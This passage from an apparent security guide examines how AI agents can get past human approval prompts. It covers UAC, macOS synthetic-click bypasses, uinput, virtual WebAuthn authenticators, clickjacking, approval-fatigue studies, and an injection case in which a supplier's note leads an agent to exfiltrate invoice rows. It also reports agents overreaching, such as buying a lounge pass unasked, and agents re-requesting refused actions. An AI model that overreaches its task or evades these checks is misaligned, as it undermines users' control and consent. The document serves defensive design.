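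Some people will look like software however good the detector is. Someone who presses Enter on a focused button produces no pointer movement. A voice-control user may activate the button instantly, and a password manager fills in a long text field in one step. A bank could respond to a suspicious pattern by asking for confirmation on the owner's phone. This would take a real customer a few seconds, and the agent couldn't press the button for them.

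## Protected system dialogs and hardware confirmation

The operating system is better placed than a web page to catch injected input, because that input usually passes through the system first. Windows, macOS and many Linux desktops can block or mark it, and some approvals require touching a physical button or sensor, which software cannot do.

How well this protection works depends on the attacker's rights. An ordinary program and a hijacked agent that can run commands both have the user's rights. Malware with administrator rights can change system settings and often the operating system itself.

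### The secure desktop on Windows

Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding security flaws, explains that before Windows Vista, any program on a user's desktop could control any other program's windows. If a highly privileged program displayed a window there, an ordinary program could use a "shatter attack" to operate the window and perhaps gain that program's privileges.

Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), under which even administrators work with ordinary rights until a program needs more. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* describes the default sequence:

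1. A program asks to run with administrator rights.
2. Windows examines the program's file to determine its publisher.
3. Windows switches from the user's desktop to the secure desktop, which only Windows processes can access. The user sees the ordinary desktop dimmed, with a prompt in front of it.
4. An administrator chooses Yes or No. Someone with a standard account has to enter an administrator's credentials.
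5. Windows switches back and, if the user agreed, starts the program with administrator rights.

A computer-use agent on the ordinary desktop therefore can't click Yes. Microsoft's *User Account Control* security guidance warns that malware can hide the real mouse pointer and draw a false one beside it, so that the user clicks Allow while aiming elsewhere. The switch to the secure desktop also prevents this.

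Malware can still imitate the secure desktop. Microsoft points out that pressing Yes on the imitation grants nothing, because only Windows can raise a program's rights. But an imitation that asks for a password can collect it. Likewise, if an agent product's approval panel asks for a secret, attackers have a reason to copy the panel.

The prompt identifies the program and its publisher, but not what the program will do. Programs also pass their rights to any program they start. If a user approves an administrator terminal for a coding agent, every command the agent runs there has administrator rights, and Windows shows no further prompt.

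Some settings weaken the protection. At the "Never notify" level, Windows approves administrators' requests without showing a prompt. Microsoft's *User Account Control* policy reference describes another setting that lets accessibility and remote-assistance programs turn off the secure desktop so that a remote helper can see the prompt and enter credentials. Software that controls the helper's session could then do the same.

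### Sending input to a more privileged program

Windows also restricts input on the ordinary desktop. It assigns each running program an integrity level, normally Medium for the user's programs and High for those with administrator rights. User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) stops a program from sending most messages to the windows of a program at a higher level. Similarly, a program can use the SendInput function to inject input only into programs at an equal or lower level, and the function's error code does not indicate when UIPI has blocked an attempt.

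This rule doesn't protect an approval panel running at Medium if the agent also runs at Medium. The developer could raise the panel to High, but the user would normally have to approve a UAC prompt whenever it started, and any flaw in the panel would become more dangerous. Lowering the agent to Low would also separate them, but the agent could then no longer click in most of the user's other programs or change most of the user's files, which is often why the user has an agent.

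Screen readers and similar tools need an exemption because their users have to read and operate privileged windows. Windows grants it through a flag called UI Access. To qualify, a program must request the flag in its manifest, have a signature the computer trusts, and be in a folder that only administrators can change. Windows shows no consent prompt when such a program starts, because some people need the program to answer the prompt.

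Project Zero found several ways for an ordinary program to take over a program that has UI Access. For example, Windows' On-Screen Keyboard loaded some of its code from a location that the user's other programs could change. Project Zero reported this flaw while examining Administrator protection, a new Windows feature meant to replace UAC's weaker protection. Five of the nine bypasses it found in the new feature came from the way Windows implements UI Access. Microsoft has fixed all nine.

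### The flag on injected input

Windows records whether software produced a mouse or keyboard event. A program can read this record by installing a low-level hook, a function that Windows calls before it delivers the input. For both mouse and keyboard input, one flag marks events injected by any program, and another marks events injected by a program at a lower integrity level.

A desktop approval panel could ignore injected clicks by checking the flag that marks them, but an approval button on a web page can't, because the browser doesn't include that flag in the click event.

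However, the flag doesn't identify the program that injected the input, so the panel can't use it to accept voice control and refuse the agent. A false value also doesn't prove that a person clicked, because a USB device can present itself as a mouse and send scripted clicks, which Windows will treat as hardware input. Malware with administrator rights may be able to do the same with a driver.

### Administrator protection

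UAC often failed because attackers avoided the prompt. To reduce interruptions, Windows 7 began giving some of its own programs administrator rights automatically, and attackers found ways to run their code through those programs.

Administrator protection ends most of these automatic approvals. When a program needs administrator rights, the user must authorize it, normally through Windows Hello with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan. Windows then runs the program under a separate, hidden account and discards the administrator rights when the program closes. Microsoft calls the feature a security boundary and has committed to fixing reported bypasses.

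*Evolving the Windows User Model*, by the former Microsoft employee spoofy (2025), reports that the change removed automatic approval from 23 applications and about 92 programming interfaces. Microsoft's team tested 79 known UAC bypasses, and the new feature fully or partly stopped all but one. An attacker who obtained UI Access could still operate the window of a program that the user had already given administrator rights, without causing another prompt.

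Microsoft withdrew the feature from an October 2025 update and released it in 2026. IT-Administrator's *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren* explains that it has since reached all devices running the two Windows 11 versions it covers, but is off by default. Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる？* (2026) reports that the 2026 release of Windows 11 also includes the feature and extends one of Windows Hello's more secure modes to external fingerprint readers, so desktop computers can use that mode.

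The feature has drawbacks for people who run agents. Before its release, Microsoft advised against using it on devices that need Windows Subsystem for Linux, which developers often use to run command-line agents. IT-Administrator reports that users without administrator rights may be unable to connect to a protected computer by remote desktop.

Administrator protection can also log each request, including the program's name, the outcome and the authentication method. The log would help establish later whether someone approved an agent's installer, but it doesn't list what the installer then did.

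### Injected clicks on the Mac

Malware was clicking through security prompts on Macs years before AI agents could. Objective-See's *Synthetic Reality* (2018), by the security researcher Patrick Wardle, describes adware called Genieo that found the prompt for installing a browser extension and clicked through it. Spyware called FruitFly let a remote attacker dismiss security prompts with the mouse. Wardle calls these clicks synthetic, but they are injected input, which a browser would mark as trusted events.

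Apple first responded by filtering clicks on selected dialogs. In macOS High Sierra, released in 2017, the prompt that guards the keychain (the Mac's store of passwords) rejected injected clicks from programs that lacked permission. It still accepted clicks from macOS itself, and Wardle found two ways to make an injected click appear to come from the system.

One bypass used Mouse Keys, an accessibility feature that lets people move and click the pointer from the keyboard. A program could turn it on and inject a key press. macOS converted the key press into a mouse click and became the recorded sender, so the prompt accepted the click. Wardle found the other bypass when he accidentally sent a malformed click while testing Apple's fix. macOS corrected the second half of the click and again became the recorded sender. This was enough to approve a kernel extension, which is code that runs in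 the core of the operating system.

Both flaws resemble the trusted submit event that follows a scripted click in a browser. In each case, the system correctly labels the later event as its own but does not track what caused it.

Apple fixed the Mouse Keys flaw by requiring the user's password at the keychain prompt, according to its advisory on the Full Disclosure mailing list. Malware that can click a button may still not know the password, so the prompt no longer depends on telling real clicks from synthetic ones.

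Some of High Sierra's privacy prompts did not filter synthetic events at all, so a program could request the user's location or contacts and approve the request itself. Wardle also showed that the program could wait until the user was inactive and dim the screen first, so nobody would see the pointer move.

With macOS Mojave, later in 2018, Apple began blocking injected input everywhere unless the user had given the program the Accessibility permission, which automation software still needs today.

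Wardle found a gap in the new rule the following year. Apple had exempted some older applications by name to keep them working. Wardle explains in *A Subtle Code-Signing Issue* that macOS checked an exempt application's developer and version but did not compare the whole application with its signature, so it missed changes to the code. A modified copy of the VLC media player could therefore click on protected prompts. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Can Bypass macOS Security Features With Synthetic Clicks* (2019) notes that the attacker needed existing access to the Mac but no special privileges, and could supply the modified application. Wardle's slides describe the bug as already mitigated.

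Accurate filtering doesn't guarantee an accurate prompt. wts.dev's *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* describes a flaw, CVE-2025-31250, in which macOS could name one application in the prompt and give the permission to another. A user could press the real button in a real system dialog and still approve the wrong program. Apple has since fixed the flaw.

Once the user grants a computer-use agent the Accessibility permission, the default block no longer applies to that agent, even in the product's own approval panel.

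An approval panel can also check which process sent each click. Wardle's slides include code that does this, ignoring clicks from untrusted programs but accepting those from the system and from software signed by Apple. This check would let the panel refuse its own agent's clicks and still work with Apple's Voice Control. But it could let through a click that Apple's software produced at another program's request, which is sometimes possible, as Mouse Keys showed.

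### X11 and Wayland on Linux

The X Window System (X11) dates from the 1980s. By default, it lets one program record what the user types in another program on the same display, capture that program's window or click its buttons.

X11 has a rough counterpart to isTrusted, a field called send_event. X11 sets it to true when a program sends an event directly to another program's window, and some programs ignore events marked this way. But a testing extension called XTEST produces input without that mark, so any agent that can run commands on an X11 desktop can click an approval panel there.

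In Wayland, by contrast, a program called the compositor draws the screen and distributes input, sending each key press only to the focused window. The core protocol gives programs no way to read another window or inject input into it. A program that needs to do either usually goes through a desktop portal, a service that asks the user for permission and can remember the answer.

The protection varies between desktops because some compositors support protocols that let programs inject input without the user's permission. Older X11 programs running on a Wayland desktop can still interfere with one another, so the approval panel should be a native Wayland program.

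Software can also create a virtual mouse through uinput, a Linux kernel interface, and the compositor receives that mouse's clicks as hardware input. Linux normally reserves uinput for administrators, but the setup instructions for some automation tools include opening it to the user's own account, and game controller software may do so during installation. Before relying on Wayland, a developer should check that the agent's account can't use uinput.

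### What happens when someone touches a security key

Hardware can require an action that no program on the computer can perform. The most widely available method is Web Authentication (WebAuthn), the W3C standard behind security keys and passkeys. Websites mainly use it for signing in, but it can also confirm an action.

The user first registers a device, called an authenticator, with the website. The authenticator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. Suppose the payment service then wants confirmation of the 40-euro transfer from a USB security key:

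1. The service's server creates a challenge, a long random number, and stores it with the pending transfer. It sends the challenge to the page.
2. The page's script calls navigator.credentials.get(), which passes the challenge to the browser.
3. The browser checks that the page belongs to the website that registered the key. It writes a short record, called the client data, containing the challenge and the page's origin, and sends a hash (a fixed-length digest) of this record to the key.
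4. The key's light flashes, and the user touches it. If the website requires more, the user also enters a PIN or uses a fingerprint reader on the key.
5. The key produces its own record, the authenticator data. This includes a hash of the website's name, a set of flags and a counter. The key signs both records together.
6. The browser returns the result to the page, which sends it to the server.
7. The server checks the challenge, origin, website name and flags, and uses the public key to verify the signature. It then approves the transfer stored with that challenge.

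With ‖ meaning that one piece of data follows another, the signature in step 5 is:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

The random challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old signature, as long as the server accepts each challenge only once. The origin check stops a phishing site from using the user's key for the real site.

### User presence and user verification

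WebAuthn distinguishes user presence from user verification. User presence means that someone physically interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. User verification means that the authenticator also checked a PIN, fingerprint or other local proof of who was using it. The authenticator data includes a byte of flags, in which presence adds 1 and verification adds 4. If no other flags are set, the byte is 1 after a touch alone and 5 after a touch with a correct PIN.

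A colleague who finds the key in an unattended laptop can pass the presence check. Verification should stop that colleague, but it doesn't identify the person who approved the transfer. If two people know the PIN, the server can't determine which of them approved it.

The server has to check the flags as well as the signature. A website can set user verification to "required", "preferred" or "discouraged", and under the default, "preferred", the ceremony can succeed without verification. Security keys can also sign without a touch if the program using them requests it, in which case they leave the presence flag at 0. A server that verified the signature but ignored the flag would have the same flaw as Anthropic's click handler, which never read isTrusted.

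A presence flag is also only as reliable as the authenticator that sets it. In a hardware key, the flag reflects a touch on the device. If a password manager stores the passkey, its software sets the flag, and malware that controls the password manager might be able to obtain a signature with nobody present. A service that needs proof of hardware can ask during registration for attestation, in which the manufacturer vouches for the authenticator's type.

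An attacker could try to register another authenticator. The Chrome DevTools Protocol can create a virtual authenticator for testing and set it to confirm user presence automatically. This authenticator can't sign with the user's existing security key, but if a hijacked agent could add it to the user's account, the agent could then approve its own payments. The service should therefore require an existing key before it accepts a new one.

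### A touch without a description

An ordinary security key has no screen, and its light flashes the same way for a sign-in, a 40-euro payment and a 400-euro payment. The browser or operating system normally shows a dialog with the website's name, but the payment details appear only in the page.

Suppose a hostile script in the payment page has prepared a second transfer, for 400 euros to another payee. It leaves the 40-euro request on the screen but passes the challenge for the 400-euro transfer to the browser. The user touches the key. Because the touch is real and the signature is valid, every check in step 7 succeeds and the server approves the 400-euro transfer.

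An extension that can change the page could do the same. An ordinary program might too, either by controlling the browser or by sending its own request to the security key just when the user expects to touch it. Windows makes the last attack harder by reserving direct access to security keys for programs with administrator rights. Other programs have to use the system's own dialog, which shows a website's name. Malware with administrator rights can bypass the dialog, but it still needs the user to touch the key.

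The first version of WebAuthn, from 2019, included an optional feature that let an authenticator with a display show a description of the transaction, but the 2021 version removed it. With most security keys, users still rely on the computer's screen to see what they are approving, and therefore on the software that controls that screen.

### Apple's secure intent

Some Apple devices have a button with a direct electrical connection to the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects keys and checks fingerprints and faces. Apple calls this secure intent in its platform security guide. The connection bypasses the main processor and the operating system, and Apple designed it so that even software in the operating system's kernel can't fake a button press. Devices with this feature include iPhones since the iPhone X and Macs with Apple's own processors.

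Apple Pay uses secure intent to confirm payments. On an iPhone with Face ID, the user presses the side button twice and the phone checks their face. With Touch ID, the fingerprint scan itself confirms the intent. Apple also uses secure intent when someone pairs a Mac with a keyboard that has a fingerprint reader.

The connection prevents software that has taken over the operating system from faking the two presses, but that software might still show the user one purchase and request another. App developers also can't attach the protected double press to whatever action they choose. An agent product could use it for purchases through Apple Pay, but not to confirm that the agent may delete a folder.

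For other actions, the developer can store a key in the Secure Enclave and require Touch ID or Face ID each time the app signs with it. A server can then verify the signature, much as it does with WebAuthn. The operating system displays the request, but the app supplies the stated reason, so a compromised app can mislead the user about what they are signing.

### Android Protected Confirmation

Android Protected Confirmation secures the on-screen prompt as well as the button press. Google introduced it with Android 9 in 2018, and the Pixel 3 was the first phone to support it. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the phone's processor that runs separately from Android and stays protected even if an attacker takes over Android's kernel.

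For the 40-euro payment, the app supplies a sentence such as "Pay 40 euros to Example Supplies?" and extra data from the server. The trusted environment takes control of the display and shows the sentence. If the user confirms with a physical button, the trusted environment authorizes a protected key to sign the sentence and the extra data. The app sends the result to the server, which verifies the signature and compares the text with the pending payment.

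If malware changes the sentence to "Pay 4 euros" before the user sees it, the signature will cover the altered text and the server will reject it. If malware changes the text after the user confirms, the signature will no longer match. This protects against tampering that a security key alone would not detect, as long as the sentence contains every detail the user needs.

Protected confirmation doesn't identify the person who pressed the button. An app that needs to know this has to add a fingerprint check or another form of authentication. The server also has to use attestation to check that the key requires protected confirmation. Otherwise, an attacker could register an ordinary software key and sign any text with it.

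The main obstacle to using Android Protected Confirmation is its limited availability. Phone makers can leave it out, and support has been mostly limited to Google's Pixels. An app must call isSupported() to find out whether a particular phone has it. Android also doesn't show the prompt while an accessibility service is running, so some people who use a screen reader can't confirm this way even on a supported phone. A product for the general public therefore can't make it the only form of approval.

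### How the mechanisms compare

The table assumes that each mechanism is working as designed and is switched on.

| Mechanism | Page script or extension | Ordinary program | Administrator-level malware | What an approval does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAC prompt on the secure desktop | Cannot answer it | Cannot answer it | Already has the rights, and can change the settings | What the approved program will do |
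| UIPI | Cannot send input to a more privileged window | Blocked, unless it has UI Access | Not blocked | Whether a person pressed the button |
| Injected-input flag on Windows | Cannot click in a desktop panel | Detected if the panel checks the flag | May be able to avoid the flag | Which program injected the input |
| Input blocking on macOS | Cannot click in a desktop panel | Blocked, unless the user has allowed it | Only partly resisted | Whether an allowed program made the click |
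| Wayland | Cannot click in a desktop panel | Usually needs permission | Not blocked | Whether an allowed program made the click |
| Touch on a hardware security key | Cannot make the touch, but can misdirect it | Cannot make the touch, but may misdirect it | Cannot make the touch, but can misdirect it | Which action the user saw |
| Apple secure intent | Cannot make the press | Cannot make the press | Cannot make the press, but may alter the screen | Whether the screen was accurate |
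| Android Protected Confirmation | Cannot confirm or alter the signed text | Cannot confirm or alter the signed text | Cannot confirm or alter the signed text | Who pressed the button |

### Using protected confirmation in an agent product

An agent product can't use the UAC prompt for ordinary approvals. Windows shows the prompt when a program needs administrator rights, and the developer can't add text such as "pay 40 euros" to it. The prompt is useful when an agent tries to install software or change a system setting. It won't appear when the agent sends email or uploads a contract, because these actions require only the user's own rights.

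Windows and macOS let an app request a fingerprint, face or PIN check with a message the developer chooses. In the simplest version, the operating system returns a yes or no to the app. An agent that can run commands might alter the app to continue after a no, or skip the app and call the payment service directly. A signature is safer than a yes or no because the payment server can verify it without trusting anything on the computer.

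The component that verifies the signature has to be out of the agent's reach. For a payment, it can be the bank's server. Deleting local files may not involve a server, so the product would need a privileged service on the computer, and only that service could have permission to delete them. If the agent can delete the files through a normal command, it can do so without the user touching the security key.

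If the agent runs on a remote machine, the user can confirm on a phone or laptop, which also keeps the authenticator away from the agent. A scheduled agent can prepare a payment at six in the morning, but the payment has to wait until the user is awake to confirm it.

Every confirmation also interrupts the user. If an agent takes 60 actions in a day and the user spends ten seconds confirming each one, they spend ten minutes on confirmations, not counting the time needed to return to other work. Microsoft had this problem with UAC, and its *User Account Control* design guidelines tell developers to eliminate unnecessary requests for administrator rights. Automatic approval in Windows 7 reduced the number of prompts but gave attackers a way to bypass them. spoofy expected Administrator protection to bring some of the prompts back, though far fewer than in Vista.

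Frequent requests are a particular problem with security keys, which give the same signal each time. Someone who touches a key 60 times a day is unlikely to notice if malware triggers a 61st request. It makes sense to keep the key for actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment to a new supplier, and use an ordinary click in a protected panel for easily reversed ones, such as saving a draft.

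Some users will lose keys, change phones or have a disability that makes a particular device unusable, so the product needs more than one method of confirming approval. A second security key or a passkey on another device can provide similar protection. If an "I don't have my key" option leads to an Allow button on a web page, an attacker will choose that option and can use a script to forge the approval, even though the user owns a security key.

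## Real clicks that do not express consent

A user can click Allow without agreeing to anything. An attacker may have hidden the button under something else, or the user may have approved so many requests that they no longer read them. Either way, the click is real, so isTrusted is true and no test of the input finds anything wrong.

### Clickjacking with an invisible frame

Clickjacking means getting a person to click a control they cannot see or do not recognise. Its classic form uses a frame, an area of a web page that displays a second page. Suppose a user is signed in to a payment service that asks for approval through an Allow button on an ordinary web page. An attacker's site loads that page in a fully transparent frame and positions it so that Allow sits exactly on top of a visible "Play video" button. When the user tries to click Play, the browser delivers the click to Allow because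 it is the topmost element at that point.

The same-origin policy still applies, but the attacker's script only has to position the frame where the user will click. The payment service then receives a trusted click, with fresh user activation, in the right session.

A website can prevent this by sending a response header that tells browsers not to display its pages in other sites' frames. The header is either the older X-Frame-Options or a Content Security Policy with a frame-ancestors rule. Marking login cookies as SameSite adds further protection, because the browser doesn't send them when another site frames the page, so the user appears signed out.

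Any page that takes approvals should use both. They don't suit a payment button or chat assistant that other websites are supposed to embed. The provider can limit framing to its partners' sites, but a dishonest or compromised partner can still hide the frame.

Niemietz (2017), in *UI Redressing and Trustworthy Events*, pointed out that the W3C's trusted events are "somehow orthogonal to trustworthy events" and that people may confuse the two. Browsers also handled the problem very differently, and Niemietz found three new attack variants while testing them.

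### The double-click variant

Paulos Yibelo, a security engineer at Amazon, found a version that needs no frame. As Infosecurity Magazine's *New DoubleClickjacking Attack Bypasses Protections* explains, it exploits the short gap between the two clicks of a double-click:

1. The attacker's page opens a second window in front of itself, with a request to double-click, perhaps to prove that the visitor is human.
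2. Behind that window, the original page gives way to the real approval page of another site.
3. The first click makes the front window disappear.
4. The second click lands on the approval button that was waiting underneath.

The approval page loads as an ordinary page in its own window, so the site's defenses against framing do not apply, and the browser normally sends the login cookie. CyberInsider lists account settings and OAuth permission pages as targets. OAuth is the standard that lets a user give one service access to an account at another, and many agents use it to access a person's mail or calendar. A stolen click on an OAuth permission page can be worse than one on a single payment, because the attacker's application may keep its access for months.

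Hurley (2025) quotes Yibelo's view that the technique "affects almost every website". Almost every website does lack a defence against it, but an attacker benefits only where a single click in a predictable place completes a valuable action.

### Extension controls inside a web page

Framing restrictions also do not protect a control that an extension adds to a page, because the control becomes part of that page's DOM. In August 2025 the independent researcher Marek Tóth showed how a page could use this against password managers. Their extensions put a small menu beside a login or payment field, and a click on the menu fills in the stored data. In Tóth's attack, the page made the menu invisible, left it clickable and placed it where the visitor was about to click.

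The decoy can be something people dismiss without thinking. The CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025) mentions cookie banners, pop-up advertisements and CAPTCHA puzzles. When the visitor closes the banner, the extension fills a form on the page, and the page's script reads the form.

Tóth tested 11 password managers and found all of them vulnerable. Tóth said one click on an attacker's site could expose card details, personal data, or login details including one-time codes (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

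According to 1Password's advisory, the exposure in its product varied with the type of data. One click fills only one item. The extension offers personal details on any website, so any website could steal them. It offers a login only on the site where the user saved it and, by default, on that site's other subdomains. To steal a login, an attacker therefore also has to control a page there, which is harder but does happen. Card details were safe because 1Password asks for confirmation in a browser alert that the page cannot hide.

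Dashlane, Keeper, NordPass, Proton Pass and RoboForm had released fixes before Tóth's talk, and Bitwarden followed the same month. 1Password prototyped possible fixes, examined those of other vendors, and concluded that attackers could often bypass them and that some broke legitimate websites. Its version 8.11.7.2, submitted to the browser stores on August 20, 2025, instead lets users turn on the confirmation alert for other types of data, but those who leave the option off remain exposed. LastPass told SecurityWeek that it already had some safeguards, including a pop-up notification, and described the problem as a balance between security and convenience.

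In October the CERT Coordination Center listed the status of seven vendors, including Dashlane and Bitwarden, as "unknown" because none had sent it a statement. The label therefore does not mean that a product was still vulnerable. The centre judged that websites, extension makers and users each control part of the problem, and none can remove it alone.

Tóth said the technique would work on other kinds of extension, and an agent that places its Allow button inside a web page is a likely target. Its content script can correctly check isTrusted in its isolated world and still accept the stolen click. A stolen click on "Allow all for this website" could also give an attacker far more than one stored item.

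### Overlays on phone screens

On a phone, the misleading layer can come from another app. Android lets an app draw over others if the user grants a special permission, which chat bubbles and screen dimmers use. A malicious app with that permission can cover the text of an approval request and leave the button showing, or cover the whole screen and let taps pass through. This is mainly an Android problem because Apple doesn't let ordinary iPhone apps draw over one another.

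Android 12 and later block most taps that pass through another app's overlay, unless the overlay is transparent enough for the user to see what is underneath. An app can add its own protection by discarding taps on a covered button or by hiding other apps' overlays while its approval screen is open. Hiding overlays is safer because the basic test for a covered button checks only the point the user touched. An overlay that covers the payment amount, such as "400 euros", but leaves the Allow button clear can pass that test.

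In 2025 researchers at TU Wien described TapTrap, an attack that doesn't need the overlay permission. The malicious app opens another app's screen, or one of Android's permission dialogs, with an animation that keeps it almost transparent. The user still sees the malicious app, but their taps go to the new screen. Tests for overlays miss this because the approval screen is on top.

### Checking that the user could see the request

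An approval page can test whether its request was visible when the click arrived. Chromium-based browsers can report whether something inside the page covers an element or makes it transparent, through an extension of Intersection Observer. Chrome's permission elements use such tests and ignore clicks if something covers them or they have just moved.

The test must include the whole request, because an attacker can leave the button visible and cover the payee's name. It must also include the moments before the click, because a page can keep the request covered until just before the user clicks. Other browser engines don't provide the visibility report, and the report doesn't detect a separate window in front of the browser.

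A short delay deals with requests that appear under a moving finger. Firefox has long made some of its security dialogs wait about a second before they accept a click. An approval page can do the same by extending the earlier handler:

```js
let changedAt = performance.now();
window.addEventListener("focus", () => {
  changedAt = performance.now();
});

allowButton.addEventListener("click", (event) => {
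  if (!event.isTrusted) return;
  if (event.timeStamp - changedAt < 1000) return;
  sendApproval(requestId);
});
```

The focus handler matters most here because, in the double-click attack, the approval page may have been loaded for several seconds behind the other window. A delay counted from loading would already have run out. The handler restarts the delay when the window gains focus, so the page rejects the second click. The product should also restart the delay whenever it shows a new request or changes the text of the current one.

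Someone who clicks before the delay ends only has to click again. The larger weakness is that an attacker can keep the user clicking for longer than a second, for example with a game that rewards fast tapping. A held Enter key can also keep producing clicks after the delay ends, so the page should ignore the key until the user releases it.

AccessIT Group's *Your security headers have no power here* recommends keeping important buttons disabled until the user moves the mouse or presses a key. This may be a weak defence, because a hand rarely stays perfectly still between two clicks and a tiny movement would enable the button. The company also suggests a second "Are you sure?" screen for high-risk actions, which disrupts the attacker's timing but gives honest users another screen to click through.

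Moving the request out of the page and into an extension's side panel, a browser alert or a protected system dialog removes most of these problems. The user still has to read the request, and it still needs a delay before it accepts input, because a panel or dialog can open just as the user presses a key for another reason.

### How often people say yes

Users approve nearly every request from coding agents. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at 93 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97 percent that August.

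A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic has better evidence in how users respond to plans for whole tasks, since they reject 39 percent of the ones Claude presents. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, but the figure suggests that they read them.

Many users have stopped answering the prompts at all. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command that didn't reveal what would happen to the files. (Some reports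 involved both.)

The decline in attention also shows up in a controlled test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

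Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and programmers guarding their own files might do better. The testers who saw the dangerous command late may also have differed from those who saw it early. Still, even by the better figure, about five in six people approved a command they should have refused.

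Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. This makes a record of past approvals hard to interpret. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studies how people make permission decisions so that software can make them on the user's behalf, but a system trained on a tired user's clicks would learn to approve too much.

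Fatigue is not the only reason for bad approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved those seven 40 percent of the time, in a session that took about 11 minutes. Most of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and about a third let it buy a $25 lounge pass.

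Some of those participants may have liked the idea. Yan counted any action the task hadn't called for as overreach, even if the participant welcomed it. But participants saw the request for the lounge pass as a finished proposal with a button underneath, and clicking that button is not the same as wanting a lounge pass.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Better information might help people who are willing to read it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026). The screen addresses requests that look harmless on their own but become harmful because of earlier steps.

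In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks the user to approve sending the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name is ordinary, so a normal prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

The ledger shows the user's original instruction word for word, then the exact transfer that will take place, then one sentence connecting them: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and this action would send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that sentence. A monitor outside the agent's control supplies the facts. The screen doesn't label the request a violation, so the user has to decide whether it is one.

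Eighty volunteers took part, 20 for each of four screens. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions.

| Screen | What it showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Action details | The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
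| Chronological log | Also the user's instruction and every earlier event | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Comparing the last two rows tests the design, because those participants had identical facts. After adjustment for the task and other differences, the ledger's rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 points lower, with a 95 percent credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The data are therefore consistent with a large improvement, no improvement, or a slightly worse result. Participants understood the requests somewhat better with the ledger (81.7 percent of comprehension answers were correct, against 76.7 percent), though the interval for this difference also included zero.

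Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Switching from the conventional prompt to the log cut harmful approvals by 22.5 points but more than doubled the time per decision. At the ledger's pace, the 60 daily confirmations in the earlier example would take 33 minutes.

The ledger made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues also warn that people may come to trust the summary sentence even when the monitor is wrong, but they did not test this. Half the requests in the study were harmful, so participants expected trouble. Someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand will probably look less closely.

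### Asking only about consequential actions

The usual answer to fatigue is to ask for approval less often, and only for actions that matter. A user might be willing to spend 33 seconds on each of five payments, which takes under three minutes in total. If attention falls as the number of prompts rises, as it did among Anthropic's testers, users should also give more attention to the few prompts that remain.

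In Yan's study, filtering out routine requests did not make people stricter about the others. For a group of 44 participants, a model approved routine actions and passed the rest on to them. This cut the prompts from 18 to 10, and all seven overreach actions still reached the participants. They approved 46 percent of the overreach actions, no better than the 40 percent in the group that saw every request. The study was short, so cutting hundreds of prompts to ten might have a larger effect.

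A product also has to decide which actions are consequential. Copying rows into a file and sending a report to an approved auditor both look trivial, so a product that rates each step separately might not ask the user to approve either. An attacker who knows the threshold can split a harmful task into steps that fall below it.

Yan found that users mostly put off the decision when they could set the threshold themselves. A third group of 35 people wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent later asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach, and the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of it than the people who had decided on every action. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for private data, although that rule would not have blocked any required action, since none used private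 data.

The groups differed in more than their rules, so something other than writing rules may have made people lenient. The study still shows that an "ask" rule offers little protection if the user usually says yes. A "never" rule for a few actions, such as publishing financial records, would block them even when the user is tired.

### Limiting repeated requests

An agent may ask again after a user refuses, even without an attacker, because developers generally design agents to try another route when one fails. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that this also applies when the failure is a refused permission. If a user had a 90 percent chance of refusing a harmful request and made each decision independently, ten requests would have about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

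A product can store a refusal for the rest of the task and reject the same request without showing it again. It can also cap how many requests the agent makes in a given period. Both measures require few resources and do not depend on the user's attention.

Repeated requests are hard to recognise. An agent can choose another tool, rename the file or split the payment in two, and a rule that compares wording will treat the result as new. A rule that compares effects works better but may block a legitimate second attempt, such as a corrected payment after the user refused the first only because the amount was wrong. A hijacked agent could also use up the cap with pointless requests, leaving none for the user's real work.

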